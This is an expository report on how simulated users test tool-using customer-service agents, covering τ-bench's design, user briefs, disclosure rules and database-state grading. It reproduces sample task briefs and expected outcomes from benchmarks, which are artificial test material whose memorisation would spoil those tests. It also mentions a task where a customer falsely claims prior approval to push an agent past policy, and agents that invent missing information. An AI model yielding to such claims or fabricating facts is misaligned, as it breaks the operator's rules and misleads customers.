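# Realism and strict success criteria in simulated-user evaluation of conversational agents

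## How a simulated user tests a tool-using assistant

Simulated-user evaluation tests a conversational assistant by having a second language model play the person asking for help. Researchers use it mainly for assistants that act as well as talk, such as a customer-service system that looks up orders, rebooks flights or cancels phone lines by calling software functions known as tools. The assistant under test is called the agent, and the model playing the customer is called the simulated user. An episode is one complete test conversation, from the first message to the grading, including every tool call. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the other areas that now use the method.

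τ-bench is a widely used benchmark of this kind. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. The tau in its name stands for "tool-agent-user".

### The four parts of a test

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe a design with four working parts.

The agent is a language model with a set of tools and a policy, the written rules it must follow. In the airline version it has 13 tools. Six make changes, such as booking or cancelling a reservation, and the rest look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The policy has detailed rules for baggage, payment, changes, cancellations and refunds. For example, the number of free bags depends on both the cabin and the customer's membership tier.

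The simulated user is a separate language model, GPT-4 in the original version. Before the conversation starts, it receives a user brief, a short text describing who the customer is, what they want and how they talk. The agent never sees this brief. The simulated user sees only the brief and the messages so far, not the agent's tool calls or their results.

The airline database holds invented records of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read and change it only through tools, and the simulated user learns about its contents only from what the agent writes.

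The last part is the grader, a program that runs after the conversation ends. It compares the results of the episode, mainly the final state of the database, with the benchmark's prewritten answer key.

### One episode: a ticket that the agent may not change

Yao and colleagues illustrate the design with a customer called Mia Li. According to her brief, she is "concise" and wants to change her most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If a change is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The agent's policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. It forbids the agent to modify a basic economy flight but allows it to cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase.

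| Step | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The simulated user asks to change the flight. | Both sides |
| 2 | The agent looks up reservation JK9O19. The tool returns a basic economy fare, booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May. | Agent only |
| 3 | The agent explains that it cannot change this fare but can still cancel it and book a new flight, and asks whether the customer wants that. | Both sides |
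| 4 | The simulated user replies that in that case the agent should just cancel. | Both sides |
| 5 | The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status becomes "cancelled". | Agent only |

An episode ends when the simulated user sends a stop marker instead of an ordinary message. The grader then compares the outcome with the answer key, which neither the agent nor the simulated user ever sees.

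The booking was 21 hours old, so the agent had three hours left to act. It had to work this out from a rule in the policy and a timestamp in the database, neither of which the simulated user could see. The agent didn't know which substitute the customer would accept, because that was in the simulated user's brief. They could combine this information only through the conversation.

The software would not have stopped a more obliging agent from wrongly granting the request. The policy warns explicitly that the tools do not check the rules on changes and cancellations, so a call to the flight-change tool could have gone through. (Mia Li's request also broke a second rule, since the full policy does not let the agent change a reservation's destination even on a more expensive fare.) The task is a test largely because the tools would permit what the policy forbids, so the agent itself has to refuse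 the request and then find something useful to do instead.

### The τ-bench family

Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. The 2024 original has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and only the agent has tools. In June 2025, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks with dual control, meaning that the agent and the user both have tools that change the shared situation. The simulated customer has a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. Sierra released the third version, *τ³-Bench*, on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's release list. It added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The simulated user has tools in banking too, according to *Tau2*, a port of the benchmark in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of evaluations. The third version also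 corrected faulty tasks in the older domains, many of them after an outside audit by Amazon, and added live voice calls, which Sierra's *τ-voice* explains use the same tasks, tools and grader as the text version. The four text domains had 375 tasks in total when Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran them all in *UserProxyBench*.

### Why a live partner, and why a machine

Older benchmarks for task-oriented dialogue mostly tested systems on conversations that researchers had collected beforehand. That cannot work for an episode like Mia Li's, because her second message responds to the agent's first. "In that case just cancel it" makes sense only after the agent offers to cancel. If the agent had refused outright or wrongly changed the flight, she would have needed to reply differently, and a recorded conversation cannot include a new reply.

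Another airline task from Yao and colleagues shows the dependence more clearly. The customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, will not leave before 11 a.m., and is instructed to reveal only what the agent asks about. In the published conversation, the agent asked about the date, cabin, passengers and insurance, but not departure times. It then offered direct flights at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The simulated user raised departure times only then, objecting that both flights were too early. The agent searched again and booked an evening connection through Atlanta. If someone had saved this conversation as a fixed test, an agent that asked about departure times at the start would have received a recorded reply that ignored the question, and later a complaint about flights it had never offered.

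A recorded transcript can still be used to test an agent one turn at a time, by showing it the conversation so far and grading only its next move. But the agent in the recording made all the earlier choices, so the agent under test never has to recover from its own omissions. Failure to recover from them is a large part of what goes wrong over a long conversation.

A live partner is therefore necessary. A person could fill the role, but this takes a lot of time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in τ-bench retail tasks and expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes, or roughly nine to ten minutes each. At that pace, one pass through the 279 tasks of τ²-bench would take more than 40 hours of people's time. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times for every agent they tested, which would take people roughly 160 to 190 hours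 per agent. With a simulated user, one pass cost them about $40, including the cost of running the agent.

Simulating the customer is a small part of a test's cost and has mostly been getting cheaper. Yao and colleagues paid $0.23 per retail task for a GPT-4 customer in 2024, and Barres and colleagues paid about $0.06 for GPT-4.1 a year later. Jain and Sandhu compared seven models in 2026 and found costs from $0.006 to $0.18 per conversation. These prices also make it possible to train agents against simulated users, which takes far more conversations than testing does. Jain and Sandhu estimate that for a training round of 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, simulated customers would cost about $1,100 with Gemma-31B, a mid-priced open-weight model, while human customers would need around 10,000 hours.

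The other reason to prefer a simulated user is that tests have to be repeated. Benchmark designers run the same task many times to see whether an agent succeeds every time or only sometimes. A language model can start afresh from the same brief each time and word the request a little differently, whereas a person who has already been through the task knows how it ends. Earlier simulators that followed hand-written rules were also easy to rerun, but they needed a symbolic specification of what the user wanted, while a language model can work from a paragraph of ordinary prose.

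People are still useful for checking the simulation. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 of the original τ-bench tasks. They recommend that developers use simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then have people repeat a smaller set.

### Fidelity to the brief and realism

How useful a result from such a test is depends on whether the simulated user poses the problem a real customer would, and whether a passing score means that the agent solved it.

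Mia Li's episode gives reason to ask whether the simulated customer is realistic and whether the grader checks the right thing. She accepts a refusal in one short line, which some customers would do and many would not. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could skip the confirmation that the policy requires, leave the database in exactly the right state, and pass. The two questions are independent, so a realistic customer does not make up for a poor grader, or the reverse.

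The choice of model to play the customer can substantially affect an agent's measured success rate. Jain and Sandhu kept the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, across all 375 tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80%.

A simulated user can be good in two senses: fidelity to the brief, which is how closely it follows its instructions, and realism, which is how closely it behaves like real people in the same situation. Jain and Sandhu measure fidelity to the brief, which they call "functional fidelity". They treat the two as complementary and warn against mistaking one for the other.

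A simulated user can easily be faithful to its instructions without being realistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the standard τ-bench user ends the conversation only once it has met the goal in its instructions. Its "willingness is a fixed input, not a behavior", so it cannot lose interest halfway through and decide against the purchase, as a real shopper might.

A simulated user can also behave realistically without following its brief. Suppose that Mia Li, on hearing that the agent cannot change her ticket, had decided to keep the Los Angeles flight, as plenty of travellers would. The agent would have applied the policy correctly and respected her wishes, but it would have scored zero because the answer key follows her brief, which is to have the agent cancel and rebook. The published example may show a similar mismatch, since the brief mentions cancelling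 and rebooking and the simulated user asks only to cancel. The illustration abridges both the brief and the conversation, so there may be no discrepancy, but if there were one, the grader would count it as the agent's error.

A test needs fidelity because the answer key is correct only for the customer in the brief. When the simulated user drifts from the brief, the agent is graded on a different problem from the one it was given. Drift also makes comparisons between agents less reliable, since two agents with the same task may in effect have faced different customers. Realism matters because most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent will do with the public. A simulated user that keeps perfectly to its brief may still, as Jain and Sandhu note, underrepresent real users' dialects, accessibility needs or hostile behaviour. Zhou and colleagues point out that doing well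 with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator.

Realism and strict success criteria conflict to some extent because the grader compares the final database with a single correct result. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and revised each brief until they were confident that it allowed only one outcome under the policy. Even an unstated preference between two payment methods was a defect, because the simulated user might choose differently on different runs and so change the final database. Real customers arrive with many such preferences undecided. A simulated customer who might keep the ticket, cancel it or hang up would be more realistic, but there would no longer be a single correct outcome to grade against.

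## What the simulated user knows and what it is told to pursue

The brief for a language model playing a customer has to specify who the customer is, what they want, what they would settle for, and what they cannot know. Yao and colleagues put this into one paragraph per task. Barres and colleagues later divided it into labelled fields, and some newer benchmarks limit the simulated user's knowledge even more tightly. Separating what a user can tell the agent from what the user wants to find out is an older idea than language models.

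### The agenda-based simulator

In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) built a simulated user to train a spoken dialogue system that recommended bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town. They had no real conversations to train the system on, and couldn't easily collect any until it worked. A typical training run used 60,000 simulated dialogues.

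Schatzmann and colleagues' simulated user worked with symbolic "dialogue acts" such as inform(drinks = beer) instead of sentences. They wrote the user's state as *S* = (*A*, *G*), where *G* is the goal and *A* is the agenda, a stack of things the user still means to say. They split the goal into *G* = (*C*, *R*), where the constraints *C* describe the place the user is looking for and the requests *R* are the details the user wants to learn about it.

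In the worked example, the constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are a name, an address and a phone number, all blank at the start. The program turns each constraint into a statement to make and each request into a question to ask, then stacks these acts with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn the simulated user takes the top *n* acts off the stack, where *n* is usually small. When the system mistakenly offers a wine bar and asks about price, the program puts a correction about beer on top of the stack and an answer about price just below it. The simulated user then insists on beer first and mentions price only after the system gets the drink right.

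This simulated user could not invent a phone number, because only the system's replies could fill a blank request. A language model playing the user can invent such details, and much of the work in writing a modern brief goes into trying to prevent that.

The goal could also change during the conversation. The program let the user add a constraint when the system asked about it, or drop one when nothing in the database matched. In the example, the user asks for something cheap after the system brings up price, which was not among the original constraints.

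Schatzmann and colleagues then tested the trained system with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6%), although it misrecognized almost a third of the words. So even this crude simulated user was good enough to train a system that helped real callers, at least with finding a bar or a hotel.

The scheme fits customer service less well. In a search for a bar, "central" is both what the user knows and what the user wants. In customer service, a postcode is only a fact to give when the agent needs it, while a cancelled order is a goal to pursue. Customers also have conditional wishes, such as cancelling one item or, failing that, the whole order. These have no obvious place in a list of constraints but can be described in a paragraph of prose.

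### From one paragraph to four fields

The sample retail task that Yao and colleagues print in full is about a customer called Mei Davis. Her one-paragraph brief gives her name and postcode. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She is to mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear the saving for both. The brief ends, "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

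The agent can do only one of them, because the retail policy allows a single return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle would refund her $54.04, and the exchange would save her $41.64. The answer key therefore requires the agent to return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and state both amounts in its messages.

A language model given this paragraph has to work out which sentences to say at once, which to keep for later and which only affect tone, something a person acting the part would do without effort. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues rewrote the briefs with four main fields: the reason for the call, known information, unknown information and task instructions. Their retail example is a customer called Ivan Hernandez.

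| Field | Ivan Hernandez's brief, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Reason for call | He wants the delivery status of order W4284542. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. Failing that, he wants to cancel the whole order with the refund on a gift card. Failing that, he does not want to cancel. |
| Known information | His name, his user ID, and that he lives in San Diego, 92133. |
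| Unknown information | The shipping status, whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift card refunds, and his own email address. |
| Task instructions | Start by asking when the order will arrive. If it has not shipped, ask to cancel the purifier. If the agent refuses, ask to cancel everything. If the refund cannot go to a gift card, decline to cancel. Stay polite, brief and firm. |

The reason for call gives the simulated user something to open with. Without it, the simulator has to choose an opening from everything it has been given, and may recite all of it. The agent would then learn the whole goal from the first message and have little left to find out.

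Ivan's brief only partly avoids this, because his reason for call contains the entire chain of fallbacks. The first line of the task instructions holds him back by having him start with the arrival date. The brief for Emma Kim, a τ³-bench airline customer, is tidier. In the version printed in the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, her reason for call covers only the reservation she wants to cancel and her excuse for being late, and her reply to a refusal is in the task instructions.

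Known information is mostly what the agent needs to identify the customer. The retail policy requires the agent to find the account by email, or by name and postcode, even when the customer has already given a user ID. The agent therefore can't identify Ivan from his user ID alone and needs his postcode.

Mixing such facts with the wishes can lead the simulator to treat a fact as a demand. If one paragraph said that Ivan lives in San Diego and wants something done about his order, a simulator might ask the agent to send the order to San Diego. The agent is allowed to change the address on an order that has not shipped, so it could comply, alter the database and fail the task. The fields reduce this risk only if the author sorts the facts correctly. One telecom brief lists the customer's lack of wifi under "reason for call", alongside the complaint about slow mobile data, and a simulator could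 easily report the missing wifi as a second fault.

Unknown information is listed to stop the simulator from making things up. A simulator asked for Ivan's email address could easily build one from his user ID, ivan_hernandez_6923, because addresses in the retail database also use a name followed by four digits. The guess would always be wrong, because the code that Yao and colleagues used to generate the customers draws different numbers for the ID and the email. The agent would then look up an account that does not exist, and would have to work out that the customer had misled it.

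In principle this field is redundant, because the general instructions that every τ²-bench simulator receives already tell it to treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. Authors often leave the field empty, as they did for Emma Kim. It is most useful for facts that a model would be inclined to invent. Barres and colleagues found that invented details were usually harmless, since the agent could recover from them. Forgotten constraints were more serious and often made a task impossible to complete.

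Listing something as unknown in the prompt is also less effective than withholding it. The simulator doesn't know the shipping status, because it never sees the database. But a language model has learned a lot about how online shops work from its training data, and a line in a prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. A model playing Ivan might expect the shop to refuse a partial cancellation, and so ask to cancel everything right away. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), on simulating users with limited knowledge, cites earlier findings that language models "inherently struggle to adhere to knowledge constraints".

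The task instructions contain Ivan's plan, and nearly every line of it depends on something the agent says first. Offering a fallback too early makes the task easier. The policy allows an agent to change the address, payment method or product options of a pending order, but not to remove one item. If Ivan opens by offering to cancel everything, the agent never has to discover or explain this limit, and it skips a step where weaker agents might go wrong, for example by telling him that they have removed the purifier.

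A cancelled order is refunded to the original payment method, so unless Ivan paid by gift card, he should decline to cancel, and the correct result is an untouched order. That result depends on his wish for a gift card refund, which the brief lists under reason for call but doesn't repeat in the line of the task instructions that has him ask to cancel everything. A simulator that follows the instructions line by line could ask for the cancellation, confirm it, and never mention the gift card. A careful agent would say where the refund was going before it acted, but a less careful one would cancel the order and fail, though it might have passed with a simulator that took his refund preference into account.

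The four fields are only labels, since the simulator receives all of them in a single prompt at the start. *CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents in production, describes a stricter arrangement. Each task has a goal, some starting knowledge and a set of reactions, each attached to a signal that the user could observe, such as being told that the order has arrived. A reaction becomes available only after its signal has appeared in the user's history. Under this arrangement, Ivan's request to cancel the whole order would become available only after the agent refused to cancel the purifier alone.

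Other benchmarks divide the simulated user's brief differently. *VISTA* (2026) uses a profile, a goal and domain knowledge, which keeps personality separate from the task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives its simulator facts that the user may disclose. The opening request omits some of them so that the agent has to draw them out. Separate rules determine when a simulated user should disclose such facts.

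### Mei Davis in four fields

Dividing an old brief into fields shows how much the simulator had to fill in. The version of Mei Davis's brief below is an exercise written for this report and does not come from Sierra.

| Field | Mei Davis's brief, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Reason for call | You want to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. |
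| Known information | You are Mei Davis. Your postcode is 80217. |
| Unknown information | You do not know your order number or remember your email address. You do not know whether the shop allows both a return and an exchange, or how much each would save you. |
| Task instructions | Mention the return and the exchange together in your first request. If the agent says that only one is possible, ask how much each would save, then choose the one that saves more. Do not raise this choice yourself. You are in debt and sad today, but keep your messages very brief. |

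Almost everything under "unknown information" is new. The original paragraph doesn't specify whether Mei has her order number, so the simulated user might admit to not having it in one run and make one up in another. The rewrite specifies that she doesn't have it, which changes the task slightly because the agent now has to find the order itself.

The original also doesn't specify when she should ask about the savings, only that she wants both figures. In the rewrite, she waits until the agent explains that it can do only one thing. This makes the test harder, but if the agent processes the return without explaining the restriction, she never asks, and the agent fails for leaving out two figures that nobody requested. An author who thought this unfair could have her ask about savings at the start, though that would hint that she may have to choose.

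Her debt could be a motive, a topic of conversation or just a mood. This part of the paragraph would suit τ²-bench's optional persona, a short description of the customer kept separate from the four fields. However, τ²-bench uses personas only in the telecom tasks, and Ivan's manner is still in his task instructions.

One sentence in the original has Mei mention the exchange and the bottle together. This matters because if she mentioned the exchange first, a quick agent could complete it before hearing about the bottle, and the policy would then rule out the return. The result would depend on the order in which the simulator happened to mention them.

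### Briefs that allow only one outcome

Many of the odder details in τ-bench briefs are there to guarantee the single outcome that the grader needs. Yao and colleagues revised each brief after trial conversations, and also ran every retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4-turbo. They then checked the tasks with zero or low success rates, since a task that an agent almost never solves may be badly written.

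In exchange, grading is fast and objective. The wording, order and number of questions can vary between runs without affecting the score, and no person has to judge whether the customer would have been satisfied. But when Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail conversations from a GPT-4o agent, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the briefs, which they then corrected. They also acknowledge that tuning the briefs with one agent introduced a bias.

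To guarantee one outcome, the task's author has to decide in advance what the customer would do in every situation the agent could bring about. Yusuf Rossi, another τ-bench customer, wants a mechanical keyboard with clicky switches. If no clicky one is full-size with an RGB backlight, he will take one with no backlight. Sophia Silva, in τ²-bench, wants to book the same flight for herself and a companion and will drop the companion if and only if the price exceeds $500. Hardly anyone contacts customer service with such plans already made, and most people would look at the keyboards in stock or ask the companion before deciding.

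These customers therefore leave a large part of customer service untested. A person who doesn't know what they want needs an agent that can lay out the options clearly and notice which one suits them. A τ-bench agent can get credit for finding the option the customer has already chosen, but not for helping the customer choose. The retail policy forbids the agent to give subjective recommendations, which an undecided shopper would ask for. The ban makes sense for a test with one correct answer, because a persuasive agent could talk the simulated user into a different one.

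Yao and colleagues can reply that some of the simulator's faults are realistic. In one of their tasks, the customer wants a less bright lamp and prefers one that runs on an AC adapter. The agent recommends the wrong lamp, and the simulated customer accepts it without checking. They argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that "the onus is on the agents to handle diverse users". This seems fair for the lamp, because the customer had a definite preference and the agent got it wrong, whether or not the customer noticed. The argument is less convincing for preferences that a real customer would not have had until the agent asked.

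The requirement for a single outcome comes from the grader, not from simulation itself. Schatzmann and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct if the venue met all the constraints, so more than one venue could be correct. Under such a rule, the simulated user can narrow its requirements partway through the conversation if the grader tracks the change. Grading by comparing whole databases does not allow this.

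### Knowledge as a list of questions and answers

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AppWorld-UL* that τ-bench gives its simulated user too much freedom. The user has to answer questions, judge the agent's work, correct mistakes and decide when to stop, so it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the simulator caused a failure. Their alternative gives the user much less to do and defines exactly what the user knows.

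Chen and colleagues started from AppWorld, an existing benchmark in which an agent runs errands for one person across nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. The agent can finish the original tasks without asking anything, so they altered each one to require information that only the user has. They write a task as *T* = (*I*, *S*₀, *E*, *K*), where *I* is the instruction to the agent, *S*₀ the starting state of the apps, *E* the tests that grade the result, and *K* the knowledge that only the user has. *K* is empty in the original tasks, and in the altered ones it is a set of question-answer pairs covering the missing information.

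Some gaps are ambiguities. In one task, a user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an email, but there are two such notes. *K* includes the question of which note to attach, along with the answer, which is the one about motivation. Other tasks are impossible as stated. For example, a user wants an announcement forwarded to an address that does not exist, and supplies the right address when the agent reports the problem. A third group requires the agent to check something before acting. In one of these tasks, a user buying things for his brother asks to be told if the money his brother sent does not match the total. The agent reports a mismatch, and the explanation is that the brother forgot to list an item.

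The simulated user is a language model that is given the instruction, the conversation and *K*. Before replying, it writes out which pair, if any, matches the agent's question. If one matches, it gives that pair's answer in natural wording. If none does, it dismisses the question with a line such as "Find/Decide it yourself". It is not allowed to volunteer information or ask questions.

Because the simulator identifies the pair it is using, a program can record which of the required questions the agent has asked. On the main score, interactive task goal completion, an agent passes a task only if the final state passes every test and the agent has asked for everything in *K*. An agent that guesses the right workout note without asking fails. Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that solves each task using the answers in *K*, and ran it to confirm that the task was solvable. Each alteration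 took about six hours. The result was 516 tasks, of which 210 combine two or three kinds of gap.

The best agent Chen and colleagues tested, based on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of all tasks and 35.7% of the combined ones. GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% overall, and they used it to find out how much of the difficulty came from having to ask.

| Condition for the GPT-5.5 agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Normal: the agent must ask the user | 41.8% |
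| The agent receives everything in *K* at the start | 78.1% |
| The user refuses to answer | 12.8% |
| Original AppWorld tasks, with nothing missing | 85.3% |

The jump from 41.8% to 78.1% suggests that the agent could do most of the work once it had the information, but mainly struggled to get it. The comparison is a little uneven because only the normal condition also requires the agent to have asked the right questions. In failed runs, the agent often did not notice that information was missing, or noticed and made up an answer.

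When the simulated user refused to answer questions, the agent still reached the correct final state in 24.5% of the ambiguous tasks, presumably by guessing, which is not hard when there are only two workout notes to choose from. Grading only the final state would have counted those guesses as successes, so the score also depends on the questions the agent asks.

Restricting the simulated user also seems to have made it more reliable. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies, all from tasks with a single kind of gap, and judged four (1.3%) to be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored between 39.2% and 44.5%, depending on which model played the user. Jain and Sandhu found a much wider range, 64% to 80%, for the same agent model on the τ-bench family, but they tried seven user models, while Chen and colleagues tried only three, all from OpenAI.

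In the check on questions, a program counts the pairs, but a language model decides whether a question matches one. If the simulator misreads a vague question, the agent may get credit for something it did not really ask or lose credit for something it did ask.

Unnecessary questions also don't lower the score. Only about 60% of the Claude agent's questions matched anything in *K*. Chen and colleagues chose not to penalise the rest, because many AppWorld tasks have several valid solutions and nobody can list every sensible question in advance. That choice is reasonable, but an agent could ask dozens of unnecessary questions and still get full marks, so the number of questions has to be reported separately, as Chen and colleagues do.

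A sensible but unforeseen question gets the same dismissive reply as a silly one. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, takes a gentler approach. Its simulated user has a profile and a set of hidden facts that count towards the task, such as which friend paid for the concert tickets. It can also have extra background that keeps its replies coherent and lets it answer unexpected questions without changing what the agent has to achieve.

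The AppWorld-UL users are quite lifelike in that they start out vague or mistaken and correct themselves when the agent points out a problem. One of them asks the agent to return everything from the last 32 orders, learns there are fewer than 32, and says the number should have been four. But the correction is written in advance, as is everything else in *K*, so these users, like Mei Davis, are not really undecided.

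Simulated users that only have a list of answers to give when asked also never push for anything. In one τ²-bench task, shown in the EvalScope documentation, a customer called Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a flight that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. When the agent refuses, he is supposed to reply that a representative has already approved the cancellation. The task tests whether the agent gives in to this false claim, so the simulated customer needs a goal of his own and a reason to argue.

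## Controlling what the simulated user reveals and does

A brief like Ivan's or Raj's covers a single task, but every simulated user in τ²-bench also gets the same page of standing rules, with the task's brief at the end. Barres and colleagues print the page in full. The rules about tools appear only in domains where the customer has tools. The other rules have hardly changed since 2025. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the τ³-bench version, which has the same rules on disclosure, invention and ending the conversation.

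### The standing rules

Progressive disclosure is the rule that does most to keep an agent asking questions: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." Finding out who is calling and what is wrong is part of the agent's job, and a talkative customer does it for the agent. One customer model that Jain and Sandhu tested, Qwen3.6-35B, opened a telecom conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Leaks like this rarely determine whether the agent passes, but in successful episodes they reduced the number of tool calls by about one. Under a companion rule, the simulator must paraphrase its instructions instead of reciting them.

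The rule against inventing facts matters more when the simulated user has a phone, because it has more to invent. The prompt therefore repeats the rule for tools, requiring that anything the simulated user says about a check or a fix come from the result of a tool call. Jain and Sandhu found that Gemma-26B broke this rule. In one episode it said it was turning off airplane mode but called no tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another it reported that a picture message had gone through ("The little bar finished moving"), although the last check had failed. A false report can do more damage than a leaked phone number, because the agent may rule out a cause and look for the fault elsewhere.

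On each turn the simulated user may send a message or call a tool, but not both. The agent doesn't see text the simulator writes alongside a tool call, so a simulator that did both could continue as if the agent had received information it never saw.

The simulated customer may call a tool only when the agent has asked for it, and should ask what the agent means if the request is unclear. Otherwise, the language model playing the customer might use its tools to start fixing the phone unprompted. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the customer has to reply that it can do only one at a time. The agent therefore can't send every troubleshooting step in one message and have the customer carry them all out. It has to choose a step, hear the result and choose the next one.

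Other benchmarks use shorter lists that keep the same main rules. In *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests tool-using agents in changing environments, the simulated user must not invent anything and must reveal withheld details only when asked directly.

A simulator may not follow a rule even when it is in the prompt. *InfoPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, rewrote the prompt for τ²-bench's simulated customer after finding that the customer often ended conversations too early or used its tools incorrectly.

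### Three ways to end a conversation

The simulated user ends an episode by writing one of three markers. The stop marker means that it has achieved its goal, the transfer marker means that the agent has passed it to someone else, and the out-of-scope marker means that the brief doesn't contain enough information to continue. The out-of-scope marker gives the simulator an alternative to making something up, and it helps reviewers find the gap in the brief.

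The timing of a marker matters because the agent gets no further turn after it. Annotators examined 50 telecom conversations for Barres and colleagues and found eight customer errors. In all eight, the agent offered a transfer to a human, and the customer accepted and wrote the transfer marker before the agent had called the transfer tool. The rule applies to a customer who has been transferred, but the simulator treated the offer as the transfer. If a transfer is the correct outcome, the agent then fails because it had no chance to call the tool.

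*One Success Isn't Reliability* doesn't let the simulated user end the conversation, so the user can't interrupt actions that are still in progress. The run ends when the agent declares that it has finished or after the user has sent ten follow-up messages. However, this also means that the simulated user can't leave when the agent is making no progress.

### Dual control as a formal model

In telecom, the agent cannot change certain settings on the customer's phone, and the customer cannot change certain settings on the account. Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

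A Markov decision process is a standard model of acting step by step. Each action changes the state of the world, and the result depends only on the current state and the action. The process is "partially observable" if no player sees the whole state, and "decentralised" if each player chooses its own actions from what it has seen so far.

| Component | In plain words | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
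| State, *S* | The agent's database, the user's database and the history of the episode | Account records, phone settings and the conversation |
| Actions, *A* | What each player can do on its turn: call one of its own tools or send a message | The agent enables roaming on a line; the user switches off airplane mode |
| Observations, *O* | What each player learns: the result of its own tool call, or the other's message | The status bar, which only the user sees |
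| Messages, *M* | Everything that the two could say to each other | "I cannot use mobile data." |
| Transition function, *T* | How an action changes the state, and what a player then observes | Switching off airplane mode changes the phone and returns a confirmation |
| Reward, *R* | A score from 0 to 1 that depends on the state | Whether the customer's mobile data works again |
| Instructions, *U* | The user brief and the agent's policy | John Smith's brief and the support manual |

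The transition function is *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* × *O*, and only one player acts on each turn. The important choice is to split the world into two databases. The agent can learn about the phone only from what the customer writes, so a badly worded question can leave it without information the customer could have checked in a moment. The databases are still connected, so if the agent enables roaming on the account, a phone abroad that could not connect before may now connect.

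Barres and colleagues use the Dec-POMDP to specify the benchmark and do not try to solve it mathematically. The model fits the benchmark a little loosely. The players in a Dec-POMDP normally work towards a shared reward, but this benchmark tests only the agent. The simulated customer follows a script and does not need to work out a solution.

### A phone in place of written instructions

In one of the telecom tasks, for example, the simulated customer is John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. His brief contains that complaint, his name and number, an instruction to show mild frustration if the first fix fails, and a description of what would satisfy him, but does not mention the cause. Before the conversation, a program turns on airplane mode and loosens the SIM card in a mocked phone, which is a small database with functions for reading and changing it. The customer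 learns about these faults only by using the phone.

| The agent asks the customer to | The phone returns | The customer tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check airplane mode and the signal bars | Airplane mode on, SIM invalid, no signal, roaming off, Wi-Fi off | Airplane mode is on and there are no signal bars |
| Turn off airplane mode and look for a signal | Airplane mode off, no signal | It is off, but there is still no signal |
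| Check the SIM card | SIM invalid or not recognised | The SIM is invalid or not recognised |
| Take out the SIM and put it back | Full signal, 5G | The signal is back and the problem is solved |

The first check on the phone returned the SIM fault, but the customer didn't mention it because the agent hadn't asked about the SIM. The agent needed two more steps to find out. Progressive disclosure therefore applies to what the customer sees during the call as well as to what is in the brief. The request in the second row contained two actions, but the customer didn't object because the airplane mode tool returns the status bar anyway.

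Without a mocked phone, the task author would have to describe its behavior in the simulator's instructions: airplane mode is on, the SIM is loose, and you will have a signal only after you have fixed both. Two on/off faults give a phone four possible states, and nine would give it 512. Telecom tasks combine up to nine problems, though some of them are on the account rather than the phone. The customer's answer to "do you have a signal now?" depends on which faults remain. The mocked phone keeps track of these faults, which a simulator working only from written instructions would have to do itself.

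It also makes tasks easy to produce, since a new combination of faults does not need a new description of how the phone behaves. Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of small problems, used a program to combine them into 2,285 tasks, and chose 114 for the benchmark.

The phone cannot provide the customer's preferences or circumstances, so these stay in the brief. In another telecom task, for example, the customer is at home in the United States, is willing to pay for 2 GB of extra data, and refuses to change plans.

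Barres and colleagues attribute the telecom customer's greater reliability, compared with the retail and airline customers, to its phone. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the phone's effect. The telecom customers also have simpler wishes, and Barres and colleagues had not tried giving tools to the retail and airline customers.

### Keeping the customer dependent on the agent

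Giving the customer tools creates a risk that the customer will no longer need the agent. Barres and colleagues want the customer to be able to act but not to solve the problem alone, a balance they call "complexity asymmetry." They try to maintain it by limiting what the tools can do, having them return only what a person could read on a screen, and letting the customer use them only in response to requests.

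Some tasks require both the agent and the customer to act, because neither has all the necessary tools. One example is the policy's procedure for a line suspended over an unpaid bill. The agent checks that the bill is overdue and sends a payment request, which the customer opens and pays. The agent then confirms the payment and lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone.

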